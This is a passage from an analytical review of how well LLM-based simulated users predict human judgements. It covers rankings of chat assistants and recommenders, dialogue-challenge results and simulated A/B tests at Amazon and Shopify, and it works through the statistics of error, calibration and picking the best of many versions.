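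The last row matters most for choosing an assistant, and the profiles made little difference there. Based on Kendall's tau for the same data, the simulator without a profile put 34 of the 36 pairs of maths tutors in the same order as people did. With the best profile, it put 31 in that order. The profiles' gain across the 27 groups therefore didn't come from ranking the tutors better.

On writing tasks, the simulator ordered 21 of the 36 pairs of assistants correctly without a profile and 23 with one; guessing would get 18 right on average. This is weak evidence against the simulator, because people saw little difference between most of the assistants. Seven of the nine had average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, while the two Phi-3 models scored 7.45 and 5.92. Each average comes from 51 conversations. If single ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, the difference between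 two averages has a standard error of 0.3, almost as large as the range across the top seven. A second group of people might well have ranked those seven differently.

The simulator's scores did reflect the large differences between assistants. With the full profile, their Pearson correlation with people's scores was 0.93 across the nine writing assistants. This measure uses the scores themselves, so an assistant that is far behind affects it strongly. If the simulator ranked both Phi-3 models last, as people did, that alone accounts for 15 of the pairs it ordered correctly, and it ordered only 8 of the other 21 correctly.

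People also rated the finished documents. On this measure, the full profile raised the rank correlation across the nine assistants from 0.57 to 0.90, but adding the instruction about message length to the same profile lowered it to 0.63. With only nine assistants, a swing that large can result from a few of them changing places in the ranking.

Making the messages sound more human didn't reliably improve the rankings either. The maths simulator that the judge found hardest to tell from real users was given a profile of the person's writing style and a length limit. Its correlation across the 27 groups was 0.63, compared with 0.77 for a simulator that was easier to spot.

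### Profiles written with hindsight

Each profile came from the same conversation that the simulator was supposed to reproduce, so the simulator had information that a developer wouldn't have before a launch. Some of that information may reveal how good the assistant was. For example, the interaction profile includes how the person expressed frustration and dealt with errors. If a poor tutor frustrated someone, the profile would describe a frustrated person. The simulated user would then be frustrated with the same tutor, and the judge might give a low rating for that reason.

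A fairer test would take each person's profile from a conversation with one assistant and use it to predict their rating of another. The data would allow this, since participants averaged more than eight conversations each.

A later part of the study partly provides such a test. Dou and colleagues gave 18 assistants, including newer ones such as GPT-5, the same set of profiles, so differences between profiles couldn't explain differences between assistants. In maths, seven of the nine assistants that people had rated came out in the same order as in people's ratings: GPT-4o (now a newer version), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large 2, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3 medium. This is good evidence that the ranking of tutors didn't depend on hindsight.

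People and simulated users rated the same seven assistants on writing tasks, and both put Phi-3 medium last by more than two points. They ranked the other six differently, although those six were within a quarter of a point of one another in both sets of ratings. Llama 3.1 8B came first with people and sixth with simulated users.

The newer assistants' simulated maths ratings are also close together, with GPT-5 first at 8.89, GPT-4.1 at 8.87 and GPT-4o at 8.84. People's ratings of the original nine tutors ranged much more widely, from 5.61 to 8.41, so the simulated users' success in ordering those nine is no reason to trust GPT-5's lead of 0.02 points.

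Simulating a new population is harder than testing a new assistant. The participants were experienced crowdworkers in the United States, Britain and Australia. A company building a maths tutor for schoolchildren has no conversations with those children to extract profiles from. It could reuse the crowdworkers' profiles, invent new ones, or first collect conversations with children, which would itself be a human study. Inventing profiles is risky. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, personas made up by a language model hardly brought the simulated customers' behaviour closer to people's.

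### Nine film recommenders

Bernard and Balog's 2025 comparison of conversational recommenders avoided such hindsight by giving simulated users randomly combined wishes, such as a 2016 film with Nicole Kidman, and no description of any real person. The researchers used 467 human conversations with nine recommenders and generated 200 simulated conversations for each pairing of simulator and recommender. People had said whether they were satisfied or frustrated, while the researchers scored simulated conversations by the number of recommendations accepted per turn.

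The nine recommenders use five designs. The researchers tested four of these designs in two versions, one trained on ReDial and the other on OpenDialKG, both collections of film conversations.

| Recommender | People's satisfaction | Score with language-model simulator | Score with agenda-based simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatCRS, OpenDialKG | 0.523 | 0.074 | – |
| ChatCRS, ReDial | 0.453 | 0.049 | 0.121 |
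| BARCOR, ReDial | 0.298 | 0.009 | 0.126 |
| BARCOR, OpenDialKG | 0.145 | 0.011 | 0.117 |
| UniCRS, ReDial | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.079 |
| KBRD, ReDial | 0.081 | 0.016 | 0.084 |
| CRB-CRS, ReDial | 0.079 | 0.011 | 0.070 |
| UniCRS, OpenDialKG | 0.048 | 0.028 | 0.091 |
| KBRD, OpenDialKG | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.298 |

The language-model simulator's Kendall's tau of 0.366 comes from the 36 pairs of recommenders. The simulator puts 24 pairs in people's order (C) and 11 in the opposite order (D), with one tie, between BARCOR (OpenDialKG) and CRB-CRS. With N pairs, of which T are tied on one side, the formula becomes

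τ = (C − D) / √(N(N − T))

This gives (24 − 11) / √(36 × 35) = 0.366.

Fifteen of the 24 pairs the simulator ranks correctly involve one of the two ChatCRS systems, which are built on ChatGPT and people clearly preferred. Among the other seven recommenders, the simulator gets 9 pairs right and 11 wrong, for a tau of about −0.10. A developer could have used it to find that ChatCRS was best, but its ranking of the others was no better than chance.

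Some of those errors hardly matter, because the human ranking is uncertain too. With about 60 conversations per system, satisfaction scores of 0.081 and 0.079 are effectively equal. But the simulator also reversed a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. People gave BARCOR (ReDial) a satisfaction score of 0.298 and UniCRS (OpenDialKG) a score of 0.048, while the simulator scored UniCRS three times as high as BARCOR.

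Most of the loss in agreement came from replacing people with simulated users, and only a small part came from the way conversations were scored. When Bernard and Balog calculated accepted recommendations per turn from the human conversations, the resulting ranking put 32 of 36 pairs of systems in the same order as user satisfaction did (tau = 0.78).

The agenda-based simulator's tau of 0.143 covers only eight recommenders, because its conversations with the best one failed for technical reasons. On the same eight, the language-model simulator's tau is 0.18, and both simulators rank 16 of 28 pairs correctly. The language-model simulator's apparent lead therefore comes mostly from the best recommender, which is easy to recognise. The agenda-based simulator did make the worse single mistake, giving its highest score to the recommender people liked least.

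### Two older contests

Researchers had seen a similar pattern before they used large language models as simulated users. *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (Kim, Galley and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2019 contest, DSTC8, in which twelve teams built travel-information assistants. An agenda-based simulated user held 500 conversations with each entry. Crowdworkers then held about 100 conversations with each of the more promising entries, and more where teams were close. The final ranking used only the crowdworkers' results.

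Li, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the Multi-Domain Task-Completion Dialog Challenge*, give both sets of success rates for 11 teams, which they number mostly by their rank with the simulator:

| Team | Success with simulated users | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.8% | 65.8% |
| 2 | 88.6% | 65.1% |
| 3 | 82.2% | 64.1% |
| 4 | 80.6% | 62.9% |
| 5 | 79.4% | 68.3% |
| 6 | 58.0% | 43.6% |
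| 7 | 56.6% | 25.8% |
| 8 | 55.2% | 23.3% |
| 9 | 54.0% | 18.8% |
| 10 | 52.2% | 54.9% |
| 11 | 34.8% | 36.5% |

The simulator ordered 44 of the 55 pairs of teams as people did, for a tau of 0.60. It ranked every one of the top five teams above every one of the bottom six, which accounts for 30 of the 44. Within those two groups, it ordered 14 of the 25 pairs as people did, barely more than half.

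Team 5 ranked first with crowdworkers but only fifth with the simulator. Its success rate with crowdworkers was just a few points above its closest rivals', but they rated its understanding 4.15 out of 5, while no other team scored above 3.78. Team 5 had built its assistant on GPT-2, an early language model with much broader training than most of its rivals' systems. Li and colleagues suspect that the simulator followed the contest's example conversations too closely. If so, Team 5 would have had little chance to show how its assistant handled people who phrased things differently.

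The comparison is flawed because each team could submit several versions, and the two lists show its best result on each measure, which may come from different entries. The submission numbers on ConvLab's *About* page show that the entries differ for four of the 11 teams, including Team 5. The simulator still chose a different winner than people did, since the Team 5 entry that won with people can't have scored above the team's best simulated result of 79.4%.

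Screening entries with the simulator also risked excluding some that would do relatively well with people. The organisers sent an entry to the crowdworkers if it succeeded with more than 50% of simulated users, but also guaranteed each team's best entry a place unless it had a serious fault. Without this guarantee, Team 11 would have been excluded, because it succeeded with only 34.8% of simulated users. In the crowdworker tests, it beat three teams that had passed the threshold.

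The next contest had more data. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Domain Task Completion Dialog Challenge II at DSTC9*, report on ten teams, with 1,000 simulated conversations per entry and 500 human ones for most finalists. Simulated and human results put 36 of the 45 pairs of teams in the same order and 8 in opposite orders, with one tie, for a tau of 0.63. Teams 1 and 2 were the top two in both rankings.

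But for four of the ten teams, the simulator gave the wrong result on whether the entry improved on the organisers' baseline system. Team 4's system succeeded with 89.8% of simulated users, compared with 85% for the baseline, but with only 60.3% of people, compared with 69.6% for the baseline. Team 7's system was 27 points below the baseline with simulated users and almost three points above it with people. Before releasing an update, a developer usually asks whether it improves on the current system, and a fairly high tau across all the systems doesn't guarantee the right answer.

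### How large a difference has to be

These mistakes follow from simple arithmetic. For each system, let e be the amount by which simulated users overstate its success, so that e = S − H. If people do better with B than with A, the simulator still puts A first whenever

e(A) − e(B) > H(B) − H(A)

The order goes wrong when the overstatement varies from one system to another by more than the systems really differ.

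In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested five travel assistants with both an agenda-based simulator and people. The assistant that came second with people, at 27%, came last with simulated users, at 27.8%. This happened because the simulator overstated its success rate by less than one point, but overstated the rates of three others by about 25 points. The best assistant's rate was 19 points too high, at 80.9% with simulated users and 62% with people, but its lead was large enough that it came first with both.

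In DSTC8, the overstatement averaged 18 points, with a standard deviation σ of about 13 across the teams. Suppose it varies according to a normal distribution and has nothing to do with how good a system is. The chance that the simulator orders two systems correctly is then

P = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

where Δ is the true difference between them and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| True difference with people | Chance of the correct order |
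|---|---|
| 5 points | 61% |
| 10 points | 71% |
| 20 points | 87% |
| 30 points | 95% |

More simulated conversations wouldn't help much, because the overstatement comes from the simulator and the system, not from sampling error. The percentages are a little too low, since part of the 13 points comes from chance in the human results. They also describe a simulator from 2019. A developer can repeat the calculation for a current simulator, but needs human results for several systems to estimate σ. Zhou and colleagues recommend simulated users for broad comparisons of models, but their human data can't be used to estimate σ because all their participants talked to the same agent.

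### Versions of one system

Most tests before a release compare a new version with the old one. There is good reason to expect simulated users to be better at this than at comparing unrelated systems. Two versions of an assistant behave alike in most ways, so simulated users should overstate their success by similar amounts, and more of the error should cancel. But successive versions usually differ by only a few points, so even a small remaining error can reverse their ranking.

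How much of the simulator's error cancels depends on what the developer changed. Fixing a database query should help people and simulated users about equally. But an update that makes the assistant ask fewer questions would hurt people who leave out details, while simulated users that volunteer everything would just have shorter conversations. The simulator could then rank the worse version higher.

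Bernard and Balog conclude that language-model simulators are a viable way to compare versions of the same recommender, but their evidence is weak. Four of their designs came in two versions, and by their published scores the simulator ordered only two of the four pairs correctly. They report UniCRS as the only failure, but the simulator also reversed the two BARCOR versions, scoring the one people preferred at 0.009 and the other at 0.011. In both failures, the simulated scores differed by only 0.002, so a cautious developer would have treated them as ties. For BARCOR, that developer would have missed that people's satisfaction was twice as high with one version as with the other. Bernard and Balog also say that simulated results need human validation.

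*Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) tests whether a simulator can rank systems correctly. The researchers prepared three variants of one system and predicted their order of quality. A simulator passed only if its ratings put all three in that order. Forty people who also tried the variants told them apart more reliably than the best simulator did. As with the deliberately bad recommender in *ConvApparel*, a simulator could pass this test and still miss a difference of a few points between two ordinary releases.

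## Predicting recorded preferences and the results of live A/B tests

Companies that run online shops or recommenders can check a simulator against human data they already have, without recruiting anyone. They can use logs of what each customer chose to test whether a simulated user shares a particular person's taste. Past A/B tests provide a more direct check because they estimate the treatment effect itself, H(B) − H(A), often from thousands or millions of real customers.

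### Recognising what a person chose

To test whether a simulated user matches a person's taste, researchers build it from part of that person's history. They then show it a list that mixes items the person chose with items the person didn't, and ask it to identify the chosen ones.

*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi et al., 2026) ran this test on ContextSim, a simulator for recommender systems. For each person, a language model wrote five possible descriptions of their age, occupation, personality and so on, and kept the one that best fit the person's history. The researchers also fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to explain why people had made their past choices. They generated daily schedules too, so a simulated user might look for a film at home in the evening with little energy left.

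Each of 1,000 simulated users sorted 20 items. Precision is the share of the items they marked as chosen that the person really had chosen, and recall is the share of the chosen items that they marked. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These are the results for MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings:

| Unchosen films per chosen film | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 from marking every film |
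|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.831 | 0.789 | 0.809 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.841 | 0.551 | 0.666 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.861 | 0.381 | 0.528 | 0.18 |

Some of the fall in F1 reflects a harder task, since marking every film also scores much worse when a larger share of the films are unchosen. But the fall in recall is a real weakness, because someone who judged each film separately would recognise the same share of their favourites whatever else was on the list. ContextSim's simulated users recognised 79% of their favourites in the balanced lists and only 38% when nine in ten films were unchosen.

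The figures for the hardest lists are also inconsistent. Two of the 20 films in each list were chosen, so the precision and recall in the last row imply that simulated users sorted about 93% of films correctly. Bougie and colleagues report 71.2%, which is worse than the 90% achieved by marking no films. If the 71.2% and the recall are both right, precision is about 0.14 and F1 about 0.21, hardly better than marking every film. The older simulators in the same comparison show the same discrepancy, so the cause is probably the calculation rather than ContextSim.

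Picking out the films a person has rated is even harder in a realistic catalogue, where most films are unrated. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* that this version of MovieLens covers 6,040 people and 3,952 films, and contains ratings for 4.19% of the possible pairs. The average person has therefore rated about 166 films, and there are 23 unrated films for each rated one. If a simulated user went through the whole catalogue with the same error rates as on the balanced lists, it would pick out 131 of the 166 films, along with about 608 that the person never rated, for an F1 of 0.29.

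Many of those 608 might not be mistakes, because people can't choose films they have never come across. Any log is therefore a limited record of taste. A recommender is useful when it suggests things people would like but haven't found, and these appear in the log as unchosen.

The same problem affects some studies presented as simulations of A/B tests. Zhang and colleagues had simulated users browse film pages with posters, click, rate and eventually tire. They tried five recommenders, from random suggestions to a modern neural network, and the simulated click rates ranked them in the same order as the "real-world" results. Those results measure how well each recommender's list matched choices that the researchers had held back from the log, not how users responded in a live test. Bernard and Balog found that this kind of score, calculated on a fixed dataset, had almost no relation to users'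 satisfaction with conversational recommenders.

The click rate also depended heavily on the language model. Simulated users clicked on 23.3% of the random suggestions with GPT-4o, 8.7% with GPT-4o-mini and 29.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### ContextSim and 55 tests on a food platform

Bougie and colleagues also compared ContextSim with 55 past A/B tests on a large food recommendation platform. Each test compared several recommendation methods, mainly by the average number of pages visited. The researchers created one simulated user for every real user in a test, using only data from before the test began, and calculated the rank correlation between the simulated and real results.

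ContextSim had a higher correlation than three older simulators, and the differences were statistically significant. However, the paper shows the correlations only in a chart, without giving the numbers. The correlation also appears to be based on levels of engagement rather than treatment effects. Suppose people visit about eight pages in one test and four in another, whichever recommender they get. A simulator could reproduce that difference, achieve a high correlation and still pick the wrong recommender in both tests.

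The researchers then used ContextSim to choose settings for a recommender and deployed it to real users. On average, people viewed 58.9% of the recommended items, compared with 52.1% for the original settings and 53.5% for settings chosen with a standard offline score. Satisfaction rose from 3.82 to 4.24. However, Bougie and colleagues do not describe the deployment as randomised. If different settings ran in different weeks or for different users, some of the improvement could have another cause.

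### Simulated shoppers on live websites

Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT A/B*, ran a simulated test alongside a live one on Amazon.com. The new version of the site removed less relevant options from the panel of filters next to the search results. The live test involved 2 million people, and the simulated test used 1,000 language-model shoppers, 500 for each version.

The simulated shoppers made 403 purchases with the full panel and 414 with the shorter one. Lu and colleagues report that this difference is significant (χ² = 5.51) and points the same way as the live test. But if 403 and 414 out of 500 shoppers bought something, χ² is only about 0.8, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than a third of the time. A random guess would also match the direction of a single live test half the time.

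The simulated shoppers were also less active than people. With the full panel, people searched 6.4 times per session and took 16 actions, while simulated shoppers searched 1.4 times and took six. Lu and colleagues recommend the system for early piloting and say that it doesn't replace tests with real users.

Shopify, which provides software for online shops, has tested its simulator, SimGym, on many more changes. SimGym divides a shop's past visits into five groups by behaviour, such as how long people browse and whether they buy. A language model creates shoppers to match each group, with scores for traits such as price sensitivity and interest in ethical products. Each simulated shopper browses the live shop, remembers what it has seen, and decides whether to add anything to the cart. The main measure is how much a new design changes the share of visits in which a shopper adds something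 to the cart.

*SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026) used 20 shops that had switched to a new visual theme. It compared each shop before and after the switch, not in a randomised test. The study excluded shops where promotions, price changes or the season might explain the difference, and selected shops with a measurable difference between the themes. SimGym correctly predicted the direction of the change in 69% of shops, and its predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.64.

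The second *SimGym* study (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026) is stronger. It used A/B tests of themes in 50 shops across 16 countries, and gave the simulated shoppers screenshots as well as text. With 600 simulated shoppers per shop, SimGym got the direction right in 77% of shops (95% confidence interval 66% to 87%). The correlation was 0.55 (0.32 to 0.72).

The main results don't include a baseline score for always predicting an increase. If two thirds of the new themes had raised the rate, that baseline would have been 67%, which is within SimGym's margin of error. The correlation is better evidence, because predicting the same increase for every shop can't produce a correlation. A correlation of 0.55 means that the predictions, after the best possible rescaling, account for only about 30% of the variation between shops, though that would still be useful for deciding which designs to try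 first.

SimGym's accuracy also depends on details that a developer might not expect to matter so much:

| Version of SimGym | Correct direction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full version, with Gemini 3 Flash | 77% | 0.55 |
| Without screenshots | 70% | 0.49 |
| Without screenshots, with the open model GPT-OSS | 59% | 0.41 |
| Without the traits drawn from the shop's customers | 44% | 0.02 |
| Without memory of earlier pages | 42% | 0.00 |

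Simulated shoppers without traits still had something to buy and instructions on when to buy it, but their results were useless for prediction. A developer who builds a similar simulator therefore can't assume it will match SimGym's 77% without checking it against their own past tests.

### Forty marketing tests with clear results

In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues at Amazon (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 935 customers, with profiles based on months of real shopping behaviour. Each simulated customer rated both versions from 1 to 10 based on pictures, without browsing. The average ratings favoured the winning version in 15 of 20 tests that measured clicks and 16 of 20 that measured subscriptions.

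When each simulated customer saw one version at a time and answered yes or no, only 8 of 20 predictions were right for each measure. Comparing the two versions helps the model detect what differs, but a real customer in an A/B test sees only one version and may not notice the difference.

Accuracy also depended on the model. With side-by-side ratings, Sonnet 4.5 got 78% of the 40 tests right, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 got 70%, and the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 got 60%. The researchers chose the question format on the same 40 tests used to measure accuracy, so the headline figures are probably a little too high.

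When the model answered once without a customer profile, it was right in 9 of 20 click tests and 13 of 20 subscription tests. It got 15 of the click tests right with profiles of heavy shoppers and 12 with profiles of a more representative group. The profiles therefore seem to help, but perhaps not because they represent the population accurately. Benomar and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on generic reasoning when a profile contains little shopping history.

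These accuracy figures apply only to tests with fairly clear results. The researchers started with more than 90 candidate tests and removed those whose results were too uncertain to call positive, negative or negligible. Before a live test, developers don't know which changes will have a clear result, so they can't restrict themselves to those.

### Amazon's simulated trials

*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) examines 67 marketing tests at Amazon. It is the most informative of these studies because it includes inconclusive results and compares its simulator with simple rules that use no information about the test.

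They define a simulated randomised controlled trial as one in which a simulator receives a profile, a context and a task for each customer, and returns an outcome. In their example, the profile describes a 35-year-old frequent shopper who likes electronics. The context is either the current banner, which offers free shipping on orders of $25 or more, or a new one that says members save 20% today. The task is to decide whether this customer clicks, and the outcome is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The estimated effect is the average outcome with the new banner minus the average with the old one.

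Let τ be the true effect, τ̃ the effect the simulator would produce if it simulated every eligible customer, and τ̂ its estimate from a sample of them. The total error then has two parts:

τ̂ − τ = (τ̃ − τ) + (τ̂ − τ̃)

The first part is approximation error, which comes from the simulator behaving differently from people. It includes the effect of anything missing from the profiles, such as a customer's mood or what they came to buy. The second part is subsampling error, which comes from simulating only some of the customers.

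Suppose a banner's true effect is to raise the click rate by 1 point. Simulating every customer would predict a rise of 8 points, and simulating a sample of 1,000 predicts 9. The sample's prediction is therefore off by 8 points, of which 7 are approximation error and 1 is subsampling error. Simulating more customers can remove only the subsampling error. SimGym's results fit this pattern. In one run, its accuracy at predicting the direction of an effect rose from 67% with 50 simulated shoppers per shop to 73% with 300, then hardly changed as the number increased to 700.

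Hut and Masoero simulated 1,000 customers per test, each based on a real customer who had taken part in it. Every simulated customer saw both versions in random order, which is impossible in an ordinary A/B test. This removed the chance differences between two separate groups and cut the standard error by a factor of about 2.4. Achieving the same reduction with separate groups would take nearly six times as many simulated customers. But showing each customer both versions reduces only subsampling error. Simulated customers who respond too strongly to discounts will do so whether they see one version or both.

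### Why 70% agreement on direction is weak evidence

The simulation predicted the direction of the recorded result in 70% of the 67 tests. This sounds much better than a coin flip, but there are more useful comparisons:

| Method | Agreement with the recorded direction |
|---|---|
| Flipping a coin | 50% |
| Always guessing "positive" | 57% |
| Repeating the real A/B test | 69% |
| Simulation | 70% |

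Repeating the real test gives such a low figure because most of the effects were tiny, so chance often decided which version came out ahead. If a test has a probability r of finding the true direction, two independent runs of it agree with probability

r² + (1 − r)²

If all the tests were equally reliable, a figure of 69% would mean that r is about 0.81, so someone who knew the true direction of every effect would match only about 81% of the recorded results. The 69% is therefore a ceiling only for forecasts that are no more informative than another live test.

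With only 67 tests, the simulator's accuracy has a standard error of 6 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 82%. That interval covers nearly the whole range between always guessing "positive" and knowing every true direction, so 67 tests are too few to show where in that range the simulator falls.

The simulation was right in 47 tests, compared with 38 for always guessing "positive". That nine-test lead could reflect some real information about the direction of effects, but the lead was smaller in the version with separate groups, which was right 65% of the time. The simulator also tended to predict positive effects, which raises its accuracy when most of the recorded results are positive, even if it can't tell good banners from bad ones. Always guessing "positive" never screens out a bad idea, so a developer who wants to do that needs to know how often the simulator's negative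 predictions are right.

Two other measures take confidence into account, and the simulation did poorly on both. The first, sign overlap, scores each test as 1 − |p − q|, where p is the probability of a positive effect according to the real test and q is the probability according to the simulation. The simulation was often too confident and averaged 0.70, while answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.75.

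The second measure sorts each test into launch, harmful or inconclusive by the probability of a positive effect. The simulated and real results fell into the same category 41% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Hut and Masoero conclude that the uncalibrated simulator is not yet useful for launch decisions and that its agreement on direction is not clear evidence of any real signal.

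### Oversized effects, and what calibration corrects

The overconfidence arises because the simulated effects are too large. The average error was 0.0893, several times the median size of the real effects. Hut and Masoero call this behavioural amplification, because simulated customers respond more decisively to a difference than real ones do. The task may also contribute, since the model has to decide whether a customer clicks on a banner that many real customers scroll past without reading.

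To correct this, the researchers used data from before each test, when every customer still saw the old version. They simulated this period and compared the simulated outcomes with what the same customers had actually done. From this comparison they fitted a correction called Platt scaling, which converts a simulated outcome x into a more realistic probability:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

They then applied the correction to the simulated outcomes of the test itself. On 16 of the 67 tests, this cut the squared error about 77-fold, excluding the part of the error due to noise in the real results.

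Much of that gain may come simply from making every estimate smaller. If simulated outcomes are either 0 or 1, as in the banner example, the corrected effect is

(f(1) − f(0)) × the original effect

If customers who click in the simulation have a 6% chance of clicking in reality and the others have a 2% chance, the correction multiplies the simulated effect by the difference, 0.04. A 10-point gain becomes a 0.4-point gain. The correction normally keeps the predicted direction, reversing it only if customers who click in the simulation are less likely than the others to click in reality. It also can't account for how people respond to the new version, because nobody has seen it yet.

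An invented example shows how much shrinking alone can reduce error. Suppose every real effect is 1 point up or down, every simulated effect is 9 points up or down, and the simulated direction is chosen at random. The squared error is 64 when the direction is right and 100 when it is wrong, for an average of 82. Predicting zero every time cuts the squared error 82-fold, to 1, without using any information about the tests.

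Hut and Masoero don't report the error from predicting zero, but their other figures allow a rough comparison. Across all 67 tests, the squared error before calibration was 0.0222, or a typical error of about 0.15. If the 16 tests were similar, a 77-fold reduction in squared error would leave a typical error of about 0.017. The median real effect was several times smaller than 0.0893, so it may well have been about 0.017 too. Predicting no effect could therefore have done about as well as the calibrated simulation. To show that calibration does better than predicting zero, researchers would need to report both errors for the same tests.

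Simulated effects can also be too small, so shrinking them isn't a general solution. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) examined experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of the website's headline tests, and found that a language model's uncorrected output recovered only 39% of the effect on people. That estimate would have to be multiplied by about 2.6, whereas Amazon's simulated effects had to be made much smaller. Persson and colleagues closed the gap with a flexible correction fitted to human outcomes. Without such data, a developer wouldn't know whether to enlarge a simulated effect or shrink it.

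### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The studies of direction report similar accuracy, but their authors draw very different conclusions from it:

| Study | Past tests | Selection | Correct direction | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castelo and colleagues | 20 theme switches | Measurable difference between themes | 69% | Simpler versions of the simulator |
| Li and colleagues | 50 theme tests | Enough traffic and a substantial visual change | 77% | Simpler versions of the simulator |
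| Benomar and colleagues | 40 marketing tests | Unclear results removed | 75% for clicks, 80% for subscriptions | The same model without customer profiles (45% and 65%) |
| Hut and Masoero | 67 marketing tests | Inconclusive results included | 70% | Always "positive" (57%) and repeating the test (69%) |

*SimAB* (Rieder, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result, 67% on 47 past tests. Its simulator generates customer profiles from screenshots of the two versions, without data on real behaviour.

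How the tests were selected explains part of the disagreement. If a test has a 95% chance of finding the true direction, two runs of it agree more than 90% of the time, so a good simulator could score well above 70% on tests like that. It could hardly do so on a benchmark of tiny effects, so 77% in one study and 70% in another don't show that the first simulator is better. The changes being tested also differed in size. SimGym's shops had visibly different themes, while Amazon's marketing tests often changed only a text, an image or a layout.

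Larger differences are easier to predict even without selection. Benomar and colleagues also had simulated customers rate books, jokes and films from public collections, then checked whether the simulated ratings put each pair of items in the same order as people's average ratings. Accuracy rose steadily as the difference between the two items grew. The same was true when simulators ranked conversational systems, and they mostly recognised the clear winners and losers.

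The choice of baseline explains more of the disagreement. Beating a simpler version of the same simulator shows that the added parts help, but not that the predictions beat a simple rule that needs no simulator. On Amazon's research website, another version of the abstract of *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* says that the simulator "captures directional signal", citing the sign overlap of 0.70. That score looks like a failure when compared with the 0.75 for always answering "50%".

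Most of the researchers also work for companies that could profit from simulated tests. Everyone who wrote the two SimGym papers works at Shopify, whose merchant customers would use it, and the first paper says that simulated shoppers "can reliably predict A/B test outcomes". ContextSim comes from Woven by Toyota. Several of SimAB's authors work at Adobe, and Adobe Research's *Summit Sneak winner Project Face Off* describes an experimental tool that uses AI personas to simulate A/B tests for marketers in seconds. These interests don't make the results wrong, and Amazon employees wrote both the optimistic study of 40 tests and the sceptical one of 67. But the companies control the data, so outsiders can't add the missing comparisons.

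Nearly all these predictions were also made for tests that had already finished. Hut and Masoero could base their simulated customers on the people who had taken part. Before a new test, the developer also has to predict who will take part. A company could run a fairer trial by recording the simulator's prediction for every new A/B test before it starts, then scoring every prediction, including those for tests that turn out to be inconclusive.

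## Why the final test needs real people

Even if a simulator had correctly predicted every A/B test a company ever ran, its next prediction would be about a version no customer has used. The developer would have to assume that the simulator is as accurate for the new version as it was for the old ones.

### A new release lies outside the evidence

Researchers validate a simulator by comparing its results with people's, always for particular systems, tasks and groups of users. For a system A that people have already used, they learn e(A), the amount by which the simulator overstates A's success. To predict how people will do with a new version B, a developer can subtract that known error from the new simulated result:

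estimate of H(B) = S(B) − e(A)

This estimate is wrong by e(B) − e(A), which the developer can measure only by testing B with people. The developer knows the simulator's error for A, but no longer needs to simulate that system's results because people have already tested it.

A release changes the system and often its tasks or users too. For example, an airline's assistant may start handling refunds, or a shop may open in another country. Zhou and colleagues studied simulated retail and airline customers. They warn that their findings may not extend to coding, web browsing, research, medical or open-ended social conversations, and that each setting needs its own comparison with people.

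A simulator's error can depend heavily on the system being tested, as it did for the travel assistants that Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues compared, so a simulator validated on one system may need revalidating for the next. A nurse doesn't have to revalidate a thermometer for each patient, because its error hardly depends on the patient. A human study also has to generalise from last month's participants to next month's customers, but they all use the same system.

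The thermometer comparison does hold for updates such as a database fix, which should leave the simulator's error almost unchanged. New human results are needed most when an update changes what the system asks, how it explains things, or who uses it.

### Choosing the best of twenty versions

Developers usually try many prompts, models and settings, and keep the version that scores best with the simulator. That version's score is too high on average, even if the simulator had no bias towards any version beforehand, because a version is more likely to win if the simulator happens to overrate it.

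To calculate the effect, let T be a version's true quality with people and S its simulated score. Put both on a scale where the candidate versions have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume that T and S follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. True quality then has one part that the simulated score predicts and another part, Z, that is independent of it:

T = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) Z

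The developer picks the highest S among K independent candidates. Call the expected value of that highest score m(K). Picking by S doesn't favour high or low values of Z, so the winner's Z is still 0 on average, and its expected true quality is

E[T of the winner] = ρ × m(K)

For 20 versions, m(K) is 1.87. If ρ is 0.7, an apparent gain of 1.87 standard deviations over the average version corresponds to a real gain of 1.31.

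| Versions tried | Apparent gain | True gain if ρ = 0.7 | True gain if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.31 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 1.00 |

In percentage points, the loss also depends on how widely the two sets of scores spread:

true gain = ρ × (σ_T / σ_S) × apparent gain

Here σ_T and σ_S are the standard deviations of the true and simulated success rates. Suppose the true rates have a standard deviation of 4 points and the simulator adds an independent error to each. If the true and simulated rates have a correlation of 0.7, the simulated rates have a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Of 20 versions, the one with the highest simulated rate appears to be 10.7 points better than the average version, but it is only 5.2 points better with people, and the other 5.5 points are simulator error.

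Picking the winner is still sensible, since it is better than the average version and a developer with no other information can't choose better. A developer who knew ρ and both standard deviations could also just reduce the apparent gain accordingly, without a final human test. But finding ρ requires human results for several comparable versions, and a figure from unrelated systems will usually be too high. With independent errors,

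ρ = σ_T / √(σ_T² + σ_E²)

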